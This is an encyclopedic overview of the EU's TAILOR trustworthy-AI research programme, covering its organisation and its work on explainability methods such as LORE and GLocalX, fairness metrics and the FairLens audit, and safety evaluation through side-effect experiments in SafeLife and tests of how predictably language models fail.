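# The TAILOR research programme on trustworthy AI: explainability, safety, fairness, accountability, privacy and sustainability

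## The work package, its people and the EU's seven requirements

TAILOR was a network of European research centres that studied trustworthy artificial intelligence, or AI systems that people have good grounds to rely on. Its full title was "Foundations of Trustworthy AI: Integrating Reasoning, Learning and Optimization". The European Union funded it through Horizon 2020, its research funding programme for 2014 to 2020. The project ran from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024, according to *Foundations of Trustworthy AI*, the project page of the University of Oxford, one of the partners. The KDD Lab's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI*, from a research group in Pisa, gives an earlier end date of August 2023, which was probably the original plan for a three-year project before an extension. Linköping University in Sweden coordinated the network. Its chair was Fredrik Heintz, a computer scientist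 at Linköping, according to *TAILOR* (2023) from CNR-ILC, an institute of Italy's National Research Council.

CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, lists 54 partners from 20 countries and about 100 further labs that chose to join the network. Its official project record lists Linköping and 58 other participants, but five of those 58 are affiliated bodies that did some of the work without signing the grant agreement, which leaves 54 partners. The network was meant to connect scattered research groups, but the pandemic kept the partners from meeting in person for the first 18 months. They still produced more than 100 scientific articles in that time, though CORDIS lists only "more than 14" of these as joint work by two or more partners.

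TAILOR divided its research into five work packages. The project description lists two as "horizontal", meaning that their questions ran through the whole project. Work package 3 (WP3) covered trustworthy AI. WP4 covered the integration of three branches of AI: learning, which finds patterns in data; reasoning, which draws conclusions from knowledge people have written down; and optimisation, which searches for the best option under constraints. The three "vertical" packages dealt with particular settings. WP5 studied systems that act on their own, WP6 systems that interact with people and with one another, and WP7 tools that let people with little expertise build AI. Each of packages 4 to 7 also shared a task with WP3 on some aspect of trust, so that every group had to work on it.

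This layout reflects a view of where distrust comes from. Deep learning needs a great deal of data and produces black boxes, models whose internal reasoning people cannot read directly. Systems that reason from written-down knowledge are easier to read, but the knowledge is hard to represent and harder to acquire. TAILOR concluded that trustworthy AI is impossible without an integrated approach. The weaknesses of both methods make a decent case that combining them helps, but don't show that combining them is necessary.

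WP3 had six tasks, one for each property that TAILOR chose to study: explainability, safety, fairness, accountability and reproducibility, privacy, and sustainability. TAILOR called these "dimensions".

### From seven requirements to six dimensions

The dimensions come from the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission, published in April 2019. The group held that a trustworthy system must be lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle, and that none of these is enough alone.

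In TAILOR's *Trustworthy AI*, which they adapted from the guidelines, CNR researchers Umberto Straccia and Francesca Pratesi discuss lawfulness, ethics and robustness. Many existing laws can apply to AI, including data protection law, anti-discrimination directives, product liability rules and medical device regulation. Ethics is also needed because the law can lag behind technology or fit a problem badly. Straccia and Pratesi use the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, which concerns what the law ought to be, and soft ethics, which concerns what people ought to do beyond what existing law requires. Robustness is needed because a well-meant system can still do harm through a technical fault or a poor fit with the society around it.

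Unlike the guidelines, the EU AI Act is legally binding. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, with different obligations for each. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but harmonised technical standards and the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, still awaited approval when AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, wrote a guide to robustness in March 2026 or earlier.

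The expert group set seven requirements and added an assessment list so that developers could work towards lawful, ethical and robust AI. TAILOR's dimensions correspond to six of the seven requirements.

| EU requirement | TAILOR dimension | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None | No task in WP3 |
| Technical robustness and safety | Safety | Close |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy | Narrower: little on data governance |
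| Transparency | Explainability | Narrower: mostly explanations of black boxes |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Close |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Sustainability | Narrower: the environmental half |
| Accountability | Accountability and reproducibility | Wider: adds the repeatability of research |

TAILOR acknowledges most of these differences in the introduction to its Handbook of Trustworthy AI, an online encyclopedia, and attributes them to the project's focus. These differences matter in practice. Transparency, for example, concerns whether people can see how a system works, and explaining its decisions is one part of that. A bank could give a customer a sound reason for refusing a loan without letting anyone outside the bank inspect the model. TAILOR focused more on post-hoc explanations, which researchers build afterwards for a black-box model,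 although the Handbook also sets the goal of moving to models that don't need them.

Privacy research looks at what an attacker could learn about a person from a dataset or a model. Data governance covers the quality of the data and control over who may use it. A dataset can protect the privacy of everyone in it and still be full of errors. On sustainability, TAILOR concentrated on the energy and computing power that AI uses. It had no separate task for AI's effects on social life and democratic institutions, which are part of societal wellbeing.

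None of the six tasks took on human agency and oversight, even though the project description's first objective includes respect for "human agency and expectations". TAILOR's *D2.1 Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap*, the project's list of research problems for 2022 to 2030, has a similar gap. It lists all seven requirements and says it will discuss each in turn, but then discusses only six dimensions. Human oversight appears in the passage on explainability, which calls for people to keep responsibility for decisions that machines help them make.

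### The Handbook

Pratesi explained in CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust* why the field needed an encyclopedia. Security and privacy protection were fairly settled subjects, but explainability and sustainability were newer, and researchers lacked common ground "in both terms and definitions". The Handbook was meant to give them a shared language, using existing definitions wherever possible. It was also meant to serve both specialists and beginners, with summaries and examples where beginners could start.

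TAILOR scheduled two versions of the encyclopedia, for months 22 and 46 of the project (June 2022 and June 2024). The first version arranged the chapters by task, from T3.1 to T3.6, so it had no chapter on human agency and oversight, the one EU requirement without a task in the work package. For the later version, the editors gave each of the seven requirements its own chapter. The added chapter, *Human Agency and Oversight*, introduces the "human-in-the-loop" approach, in which a person takes part in the system's decisions, and covers guidelines, draft standards and software for human control. WP3 did not gain a seventh research task to match the new chapter.

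The Handbook is a public wiki. Each chapter opens with a short definition, followed by the motivation for the subject, a taxonomy of its terms, a bibliography and its authors' names. An alphabetical index links the chapters. Much of the content predates the project, as is normal for a reference work. For instance, four researchers at the Polytechnic University of Valencia adapted TAILOR's *Safety and Robustness* from a 2019 overview of AI safety that one of them, José Hernández-Orallo, had written with colleagues outside the Valencia group. TAILOR's own findings are in its research papers.

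### Who worked on what

Straccia and Pratesi coordinated the Handbook from CNR's Institute of Information Science and Technologies in Pisa. TAILOR's *Complete List of Contributors* gives 30 authors and their institutions, but not their subjects. Only one, Alejandra Bringas Colmenarejo of the University of Southampton, is listed at a law school, which is little legal representation for a topic whose first component is lawfulness.

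Other documents help match many of the names to dimensions, with varying confidence. Signed chapters are the best evidence. The papers that TAILOR's roadmap cites are nearly as good, since they show who was publishing on a subject when the project took it up. Researchers' own profiles also help. For example, the profile of Salvatore Ruggieri, of the University of Pisa, lists algorithmic fairness first under interests and includes TAILOR under projects.

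| Dimension | Researchers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Riccardo Guidotti and Anna Monreale (University of Pisa), Fosca Giannotti (CNR) | References in the roadmap |
| Safety | José Hernández-Orallo, Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Santiago Escobar and Pablo Casares (Polytechnic University of Valencia) | Signed Handbook chapter |
| Fairness | Salvatore Ruggieri (University of Pisa), Guilherme Alves and Miguel Couceiro (University of Lorraine) | Profile; references in the roadmap |
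| Accountability and reproducibility | Luciano Siebert, Arkady Zgonnikov, Stefan Buijsman and Sietze Kuilman (Delft); Riccardo Albertoni and Sara Colantonio (CNR); Jerzy Stefanowski and Piotr Skrzypczyński (Poznań) | Probable, from their other work |
| Privacy | Francesca Pratesi (CNR), Anna Monreale (University of Pisa), Marie-Christine Rousset (Grenoble) | References in the roadmap |
| Sustainability | Andrea Visentin, Andrea Rossi, Gabriel González-Castañé and Barry O'Sullivan (University College Cork) | Probable, from their other work |

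The Delft group studies meaningful human control, which is roughly the question of how people keep real influence over automated systems and responsibility for them. Its work therefore fits well with the requirement that WP3 had left out.

The public record does not show who formally led WP3 or its six tasks, although TAILOR does name Andreas Herzig, of the French laboratory CNRS-IRIT, as leader of Task 5.5, elsewhere in the project. The roles recorded for WP3 are of a different kind. CNR's *TAILOR* lists Straccia as project manager, but only for CNR's share of the project. Rousset was scientific coordinator for the Grenoble team. Either of them may also have led a task, as may several others in the table, but writing a chapter or running a local team does not prove it.

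### The special issue

Some of the same people edited a special issue on trustworthy AI for *ACM Computing Surveys*, a journal of long review articles. Calegari, Giannotti, Milano and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to Special Issue on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (Part II)*, report that 28 of 106 submissions passed review. The journal published them in two parts of 14 articles each. The editors had asked for surveys of at least one dimension of trustworthy AI, or of the tensions between several. Nearly all of the second part is about fairness, robustness and explainability, and no article in it has sustainability as its main subject.

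The special issue was put together by people connected to TAILOR, but crediting its 28 articles to the grant would be wrong, because the surveys came from whoever answered an open call. The four guest editors never mention the project in their introduction, though all of them have ties to it. Pratesi co-coordinated the Handbook. The University of Bologna names Michela Milano as leader of its TAILOR team, and APICe, a research site at the same university, lists TAILOR among Roberta Calegari's projects. Giannotti worked at CNR, a TAILOR partner, and co-wrote several of the papers in the roadmap's references.

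### The roadmap and the problem of vague principles

A developer who reads in the EU guidelines that a system should be fair or transparent still does not know what to build. Heintz told Törneholm (2022), in *The TAILOR roadmap for trustworthy AI*, that the ethical principles are hard to implement. His criticism was friendly, since his project existed to close this gap, and he had tried to put the guidelines into practice himself.

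The University of Bologna led the writing of TAILOR's roadmap, within a work package that the French institute Inria ran. The editors first sent a questionnaire to the leaders of the other work packages but received too little in reply to base a roadmap on. They then collected material at five workshops, one for each research package, and added the results of three meetings on the public sector, mobility and healthcare with industry and other outsiders.

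For industry, the editors wrote, each dimension has to "boil down to technical requirements". They asked for methods to do three things:

1. assess whether an existing system complies with the guidelines;
2. repair it if it does not;
3. design a new system that complies from the start.

An auditor of software that ranks job applicants needs a test for whether it discriminates, the software's owner needs a way to correct it without starting again, and the next team needs a way to build software that does not discriminate. These are different technical problems, and solving one may do little to solve the others. For example, a test that finds discrimination may not show how to remove it.

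This is an advance on the bare principles, because a researcher can tell whether such a method exists and whether it works. But the roadmap mostly describes work that still has to be done. TAILOR still lists "Which fairness metrics are more appropriate?" among the open questions for companies. On explainability, it calls for standards to measure how well people understand an explanation, and suggests qualities a standard might cover, such as fidelity and stability. A company could not have checked a product against the roadmap in 2022.

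Developers also cannot always address the dimensions one at a time. The editors warn that hiding or distorting personal data to protect privacy may make a model less accurate, its decisions less fair and its results harder to interpret. Under the guidelines, developers should pursue all of these goals together, but they must decide for themselves how much of one to give up for another. The roadmap calls for research to measure such losses but proposes no rule for deciding which to accept.

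The editors conceded that their priorities and timing were "not yet perfect" and promised a clear plan in a second and final version. AI4Europe's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap 2022-2030* (2024), published that December, more than three months after the project ended, still offered the first version.

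## Explaining automated decisions and testing them for discrimination

A model can give the right answer for a bad reason. TAILOR's *Explainable AI*, the Handbook's chapter on explainability, illustrates this with a classifier for photographs of wolves and huskies. Researchers deliberately gave it this fault by training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. A user who tested the classifier only on wolves in snow would have had no reason to doubt it.

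Under the EU's transparency requirement, people whose lives an AI system significantly affects should be able to demand a timely explanation of its decision, suited to their expertise. An organisation should also be able to explain how far the system shapes its decisions and why it uses the system. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also mentions a right to an explanation, but only in a recital, an introductory passage with no binding force of its own. Legal scholars disagree about whether the right exists.

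### The research questions

TAILOR's roadmap calls for work on models that are readable by design, such as a short list of rules, and on post-hoc explanations of black-box models. A post-hoc explanation can cover the model's whole logic (a global explanation) or a single decision (a local one).

Researchers also need to measure how good an explanation is. Fidelity is how often the explanation and the black box give the same answer. Stability is whether the method gives the same explanation when run again. Actionability is whether the person could do what the explanation suggests. These can conflict with comprehension, since a detailed explanation may match the system closely but be useless to the customer who asked for it.

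Most models learn correlations, but a person who wants a different decision needs to know what would cause one. Methods for learning causes from data work poorly when there are thousands of variables or hidden confounders, which are unmeasured factors that influence both the supposed cause and its effect.

### Explaining one decision

The Pisa group's best-known method is LORE, short for "local rule-based explanation". Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues described it in *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making* (2019). LORE needs no access to a model's code or training data, but it must be able to submit any number of cases to the model. It assumes that the boundary between the cases a model accepts and those it refuses may be complex overall but is probably simple near any one case.

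The method has four steps:

1. Generate about 1,000 artificial cases similar to the real one. A genetic algorithm starts from copies of the real case, then mixes and mutates them over ten generations, keeping the best each time.
2. Submit the artificial cases to the black box and record its decisions.
3. Fit a small decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to those decisions.
4. Read the explanation off the tree.

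In the first step, each artificial case gets 1 point if the black box gives it the desired decision, and up to 1 more for being close to the real case (1 minus the distance between them, on a scale from 0 to 1). It loses 1 point if it is identical to the real case. The algorithm runs once to find close cases with the same decision as the real case and once for the opposite decision, so the tree has plenty of examples from both sides of the boundary.

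Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 and no car, whose loan application a model refuses. The clerk's path through the tree gives a rule for refusing applicants who are 25 or younger, work as clerks and earn 900 or less. Four other paths end in approval. Two of them need only one change, either an income above 900 or a job as an employer. The others need two, such as being over 25 and earning more than 1,500. LORE reports only the paths with the fewest changes as counterfactuals, which describe what would have had to be different for the loan to be approved. The number of changes is a poor measure of how hard they are to make, because becoming an employer is harder for a clerk than earning another 101 a month.

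The group tested LORE on three public datasets: *adult* (48,842 people, with income above or below $50,000), *compas* (over 10,000 criminal defendants) and *german* (1,000 borrowers). The researchers trained the black boxes themselves, using random forests, support vector machines and neural networks. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues report in the preprint *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) that average fidelity on the artificial cases was 0.993, where 1 is perfect. For the real case, the tree and the black box agreed 96% of the time. A single tree for the whole *german* dataset had a fidelity of only 0.571, against 0.988 for the local trees, which supports the assumption that decisions are simpler in the neighbourhood of a single case.

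LORE also did better than LIME, an earlier local method from the researchers who ran the husky experiment. LORE's answer for the real case matched the black box's answer clearly more often than LIME's did in six of nine comparisons, and clearly less often in one.

The counterfactuals were weaker. In the 2019 tests, the black box gave the predicted decision for 87% of the counterfactual cases on *compas* and 78% on *german*. The 2018 average over all three datasets was 59%. An applicant could make exactly the suggested change and still be refused, which is a serious fault because people would act on this part of the explanation.

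LORE predates TAILOR, and Guidotti and colleagues credit other EU grants.

### Merging rules into a global model

*GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) merges explanations of individual decisions to describe a model's overall behaviour, so that a bank, for example, doesn't have to read thousands of them. It starts with one LORE rule per person. At each step, it tries merging the two sets of rules that overlap most in the people they cover, and keeps the merger only if it improves the balance between fidelity and brevity. When no merger helps, it stops and discards the rules with the lowest fidelity.

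The method merges rules that agree by loosening their conditions. For example, "refuse office clerks aged 50 or over" and "refuse anyone aged 40 or over" become "refuse anyone aged 40 or over". When rules conflict, the method keeps the more faithful one unchanged and narrows the other. For example, the more faithful rule might refuse applicants aged 25 or over who ask for at least 10,000, while the other accepts those aged 20 or over who ask for more than 8,000. The second rule would then apply only to ages 20 to 25 and amounts from 8,000 to 10,000.

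The researchers added a fourth dataset, *diva*, a private set of Italian tax records with fraud labels. They compared GLocalX with a full decision tree and with the local rules simply pooled. Each cell below gives the fidelity and the number of rules.

| Dataset and black box | GLocalX | Full decision tree | Pooled local rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| *adult*, neural network | 0.912 (5) | 0.917 (1,068) | 0.880 (6,838) |
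| *compas*, neural network | 0.759 (3) | 0.789 (1,014) | 0.627 (1,515) |
| *compas*, random forest | 0.870 (6) | 0.906 (452) | 0.658 (1,515) |
| *diva*, random forest | 0.854 (26) | 0.853 (976) | 0.794 (2,013) |
| *german*, random forest | 0.786 (2) | 0.830 (76) | 0.766 (210) |

GLocalX lost at most a few points of fidelity while reducing the explanation from hundreds of rules to a handful, which are also easier to check. The six rules that Setzu and colleagues print for the *compas* dataset classify men under 45 with four or more prior offences as unlikely to reoffend, and people who spent little time in prison as likely to. But the paper reports that predicted reoffenders had an average of 9.9 prior offences and the others 2.8, so the labels on the printed rules are probably swapped, an error that would be hard to notice in a list of 1,515 rules.

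Setzu and colleagues acknowledge TAILOR's grant along with four others. They submitted the paper in February 2020, six months before TAILOR began, so only part of the credit for it belongs to the project.

### The case against post-hoc explanations

A fidelity of 0.87 means that the explanation and the black box give different answers in 13 cases out of 100. Even when their answers match, the reasons behind them may differ, because fidelity compares only outputs. A customer could receive a clear, plausible rule that had nothing to do with the refusal. In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged researchers to stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead.

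Some of the Pisa group's own results support Rudin's position. In Setzu and colleagues' tests, an ordinary decision tree predicted the true outcomes more accurately than the random forest on *german* (90% against 75%, though on only 89 people) and more accurately than two of the three black boxes on *compas*. The black boxes were more accurate on *adult* and *diva*. But the trees had between 68 and 5,452 rules, and few people could follow even the smallest of them.

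*FairLens* (Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges the criticism of post-hoc methods but gives the usual practical defence, that they are the only option for proprietary software. This is a good defence for an outside auditor, who has to work with whatever the vendor sold. It is much weaker for the vendor, or for a hospital that has yet to choose a system, since either could choose an interpretable model.

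### Explanations and trust among health professionals

Explanations with high fidelity don't necessarily help anyone. In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) tested how explanations affect healthcare providers who use a clinical decision support system, software that suggests diagnoses. They compared advice with and without an explanation. Over 200 health professionals took part, according to CORDIS's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, the final report of XAI, the project behind the study. XAI had its own European Research Council grant, so this is not a TAILOR result, although some people worked on both projects.

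The study used a judge-advisor design, in which a person makes a judgement, sees advice and may then revise the judgement. The main measure, the weight of advice, is how far the person moves towards the advice. Someone who puts a patient's risk at 40%, sees advice of 60% and revises to 55% has moved three quarters of the way, which gives a weight of 0.75. Panigutti and colleagues also asked whether participants intended to use the system and how they perceived it.

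People gave advice more weight when the system explained it. But a persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis would also make a doctor more likely to accept it, and measuring only the weight of advice can't distinguish this from well-placed trust. XAI's stated goal was "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches what the system can do. To test for that, researchers would have to check whether explanations make people follow good advice more and bad advice less.

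The project's final report, which runs to September 2025, presents a newer method called ILLUME, which works in the opposite direction to GLocalX. Researchers first train one explainer to approximate the whole black box, then use it to explain individual cases. They still build the explanation after the fact, so Rudin's objection applies to ILLUME too.

### Where developers can correct unfairness

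Explanations can expose discrimination. To illustrate LORE on *compas*, Guidotti and colleagues give a rule that rates a defendant as high risk for being African-American, under 40 and a previous reoffender. In one counterfactual, the defendant is white. The defendant can't act on that, but a judge could see that race had affected the rating.

However, a rule that omits race may still discriminate. None of the six GLocalX rules for *compas* uses race, yet 70% of the predicted reoffenders were African-American, compared with 50% of the other defendants. Other features can carry the same information as race, so auditors also have to compare outcomes between groups.

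Under the EU's fairness requirement, developers should avoid unfair bias and, where possible, remove discriminatory bias when they collect data. Ruggieri's Handbook chapter on fairness, *Fairness, Equity, and Justice by Design*, lists several ways bias can arise. Past decisions may have been discriminatory, and a model turns them into general rules. Its own decisions can then become training data for the next model. Training for overall accuracy also favours the majority, because errors on a small group barely affect the average.

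Ruggieri identifies four points at which developers can intervene. For software that ranks job applicants, they could:

- clean the data, for example by correcting biased hiring records, which works with any type of model;
- change the training, so that the algorithm optimises a measure of fairness as well as accuracy;
- alter the finished model, for example by lowering the confidence of a rule that experts judge unfair;
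- correct decisions at prediction time, for example by promoting or rejecting applicants close to the cut-off.

The last option suits old software that nobody can retrain. Developers can combine all four, but first they have to decide what to equalise. Computer scientists have proposed more than 20 definitions of fairness, and some of them conflict.

### Equal by one measure, unequal by another

In an invented example, 60 of the 100 defendants in group A will reoffend, as will 40 of the 100 in group B. Tool 1 flags 50 people in each group as high risk, so the selection rates are equal. Tool 2 is equally reliable for both groups, because 80% of the people it flags in each group go on to reoffend.

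| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool 1: people flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Tool 1: flagged and reoffend | 48 | 38 |
| Tool 1: wrongly flagged | 2 of 40 (5%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Tool 2: people flagged | 60 | 40 |
| Tool 2: flagged and reoffend | 48 (80%) | 32 (80%) |
| Tool 2: wrongly flagged | 12 of 40 (30%) | 8 of 60 (13%) |

With tool 1, people in group B who will not reoffend are four times as likely as those in group A to get a false high-risk label. With tool 2, group A gets more false labels.

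The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many US courts used to predict reoffending, resembles the case of tool 2. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as high risk, while white defendants were more often wrongly rated as low risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a given score was about equally reliable for both groups. The Handbook's chapter on explainability reports ProPublica's finding but not Northpointe's reply.

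Both could be right, because they measured different things. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 how the measures are tied together:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. For tool 2, v is 0.8 and m is 0.2 in both groups, so the difference in p alone produces rates of 30% and 13%. If two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can equalise all three measures, so someone has to choose between them.

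TAILOR's roadmap also notes a tension between accuracy and fairness. If developers have already tuned a model for the fewest errors, adding a constraint cannot reduce the number of errors and may increase it. For instance, a court could raise the threshold for group A so that it wrongly flags fewer people in that group, but it would then miss more reoffenders. The real loss of accuracy may be smaller than the measured one, because courts record arrests and convictions, not offences. If the police watch one group more closely, a model can score well by repeating their bias.

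One way to ease the tension is to let a model abstain and pass the case to a person. XAI's publications on CORDIS include a 2024 paper by Daphne Lenders, Andrea Pugnana and colleagues on fair and interpretable versions of this idea.

### FairLens, an audit of a clinical model

FairLens combines explanation with discrimination testing. Panigutti and colleagues designed it for hospitals that want to check a commercial black-box system against their own patient records before using it. TAILOR's roadmap cites the work, but the preprint lists other funders.

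The researchers simulated the purchase, using Doctor AI as the commercial product. Doctor AI is an existing neural network that predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next visit. The records came from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. The researchers used 43,697 patients with at least two admissions, trained the model on about three quarters of them and kept 9,662 for the audit.

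The hospital would first check the model's overall performance. Doctor AI's ten most likely diagnoses included 48% of the correct ones, compared with the 64% its developers had reported on their own data. FairLens then divided the patients into 432 overlapping groups by age, sex, ethnicity and insurance. For each group, it compared how often the model predicted each diagnosis with how often that diagnosis appeared in the records, then ranked the groups by the size of the gap.

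The model did very well on infants but tended to misdiagnose patients over 65. It also seemed to misdiagnose patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes, more often than those on Medicare, which mainly covers older people. The largest gap was for black men aged 15 to 25 on Medicaid. The model predicted too many mood disorders and too few cases of schizophrenia for this group.

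That group had only 16 patients. Among 432 groups, chance alone will push some very small ones to the top, and Panigutti and colleagues found the widest spread of scores among the small groups. Comparing frequencies can also hide errors. If the model swapped the diagnoses of two patients in the same group, both would be wrong but the gap would be zero. The researchers also point out that diagnostic codes can misrepresent a patient's condition.

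In the last step, FairLens explained the excess of mood disorders by building a local explanation for each misdiagnosed patient and counting which codes came up most often. The top three were the absence of syringomyelia (a rare disease of the spinal cord), the presence of suicidal thoughts, and a record of giving birth to a single live baby. Suicidal thoughts are a sensible reason to predict a mood disorder. Hardly anyone has syringomyelia, so its absence explains little, and a record of childbirth is very odd for a group of young men. The researchers describe the group at this point as "young black patients with Medicaid", so it may have included women. If it didn't, the explanation is probably an artefact of the post-hoc method, and a hospital that trusted it would look for the fault in the wrong place.

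## Making AI systems safe and holding people to account

An audit like FairLens compares how a model treats different groups, but a model can treat every group alike and still be dangerous. TAILOR defines the safety of an AI system as the extent to which it does its intended job without causing physical or psychological harm, especially to people. The definition also covers harm to other things people value, including the system itself, and what happens when the system stops, such as when a self-driving car switches itself off in the fast lane.

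A robust system stays safe under harsh conditions, such as unexpected errors, damage or deliberate manipulation, and keeps working as far as safety allows. In *Robustness*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed, Escobar and colleagues distinguish robustness from reliability, which concerns failures in normal operation. Developers can make a system robust by preventing failures or by limiting the damage they do. For example, automatic brakes can prevent a crash when the driver makes a mistake, while a customer-service chatbot can limit the damage by passing a question to a person when it is unsure of the answer.

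The same researchers, in the Handbook's chapter on safety, divide the field into seven parts:

- foundations, such as the concepts of uncertainty and value alignment;
- specification and modelling, which means describing what the system should do and what could go wrong;
- verification and validation, or checking that the system meets its requirements and behaves as expected;
- monitoring the system while it runs, and returning it to a safe state if necessary;
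- interaction between people and machines, including overconfidence and loss of attention;
- process assurance and certification;
- the ethics, security and privacy questions that affect safety.

Many of these problems also occur in ordinary software. AI adds a difficulty, because developers often specify what they want through examples or rewards and can't list everything the system should avoid.

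### Why an average score is not enough

Most tests of AI report an average, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly. Under TAILOR's roadmap, evaluators should also find out how often, how badly and when a system may fail. The roadmap's terms for studying when a system may fail are "capability profiling" and "context-dependent evaluation". José Hernández-Orallo's group in Valencia has pursued this work in a series of papers, many of them with colleagues at Cambridge.

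Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *PredictaBoard* with two self-driving systems. System A always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. System B does better on average but fails at random. They consider A safer because its driver knows when to take over.

The conclusion depends on numbers that the example leaves out. If system B missed one pedestrian in a billion, few people would choose A. The conclusion also assumes that the driver actually takes over at night. But the example shows that comparing two averages isn't enough to tell which car is safer.

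### The SafeLife experiments

A negative side effect is unintended harm that a system does while pursuing its goal, such as a cleaning robot breaking a vase. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) examines whether agents cause less of this harm as they get better at their task. TAILOR was one of several funders.

They used SafeLife, a test environment that Wainwright and Eckersley presented in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). It is a grid of cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only if two or three are. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. Its task is to fill more than half of the marked squares with living cells and reach an exit within 1,000 steps.

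The grid also starts with green cells. The researchers want the agent to leave them alone, but the reward does not account for them, so the agent may destroy them by accident or because they are in its way.

Burden and colleagues measured the damage by comparing two futures:

1. They took the board as the agent left it and ran the Game of Life for another 1,000 steps.
2. They ran the original board to the same point in time with no agent.
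3. For each square, they calculated how much of the time it held a green cell in each future.
4. They calculated how much "work" it would take to turn one pattern into the other by moving cells around, and divided this by the average number of green cells in the future without the agent.

A score of 0 means the agent disturbed nothing, and 1 means it destroyed every green cell. In the paper's example, the board has seven green cells. An agent places one cell beside a stable structure, the structure collapses, and the score is 4/7. The score can exceed 1 if the agent makes green cells multiply. Whether that is worse than destroying them depends on what the cells represent.

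The researchers tested two standard algorithms that learn from rewards by trial and error, Deep Q-Networks (DQN) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). They trained each for 5, 10 and 30 million steps and added an agent that moved at random. Each agent played 1,000 episodes at each of 13 difficulty levels.

| Agent | Episodes passed | Average reward (maximum 1) | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
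| DQN, 5 million steps | 4.3% | 0.272 | 0.229 |
| DQN, 10 million | 9.8% | 0.417 | 0.268 |
| DQN, 30 million | 29.9% | 0.495 | 0.247 |
| PPO, 5 million | 68.2% | 0.658 | 0.324 |
| PPO, 10 million | 67.8% | 0.676 | 0.241 |
| PPO, 30 million | 70.9% | 0.695 | 0.243 |
| Random | 9.7% | 0.181 | 0.688 |

More training increased rewards but did not consistently improve safety. The agent with the lowest side-effect score passed fewer episodes than the random agent. It also explored the least, which gave it fewer chances to cause side effects.

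DQN after 30 million steps and PPO after 10 million have almost the same average side-effect score, but DQN's damage varied little with its reward, while PPO's rose as its reward went from 0 to about 0.4, then fell as the reward approached 1. Burden and colleagues suggest that the middle range contains the boards the agent has only partly learned to handle. Only PPO reached a region of high reward and little damage.

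Part of this pattern may come from the boards themselves. The easiest level has a small grid and may contain no green cells, so an agent can score well there with nothing to damage. The researchers conclude that difficulty needs two measures, one for earning the reward and one for avoiding side effects.

They also propose that an agent should act more cautiously when it is uncertain. A later paper, *How Sure to Be Safe?*, tested this in SafeLife and a second environment, Vase World, by adding a safety policy that takes over when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. Agents could achieve better trade-offs with this policy than without it.

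### Predicting when language models fail

The group asked whether people can predict which questions a language model will get wrong. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing, and rated each question by how hard people would expect it to be.

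The larger models, and those that developers tuned to follow instructions, gave more correct answers but also failed on easy questions. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong, then answer correctly when the user typed "3913 + 92 =". The early models often avoided questions, whereas the later ones tended to give plausible wrong answers, and people checking the answers to difficult questions often missed the errors. Far stronger models have since replaced all 32, so the error rates are out of date, but users still need to know which answers to check.

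PredictaBoard measures how well a user could know this. It pairs each language model with an assessor, a separate program that predicts, without access to the answer, whether the model will answer a question correctly. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 10%, and the assessor rejects the riskiest questions until the error rate on the rest falls below that limit. The score is the share of questions that remain.

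Pacchiardi and colleagues combined accuracy and predictability because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. Their measure also accounts for a car with a one-in-a-billion failure rate, since a system whose errors are already rare enough doesn't need to reject anything. The benchmark includes results for 41 models on up to 11,383 questions from one test. It also includes 5,761 questions from another test, used to check how well assessors work on unfamiliar material. TAILOR funded two of the authors.

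A good assessor needs a measure of what each question demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, a method for measuring these demands. Its 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual a question is. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, and each step up means roughly a tenth as many people could answer. The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with human ratings on a sample of 900 (0.86 on average, where anything above 0.7 counts as good).

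The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, it will probably fail, because its second ability is too low. An average score, such as DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a well-known mathematics test, doesn't show whether the model will solve a particular problem, or why.

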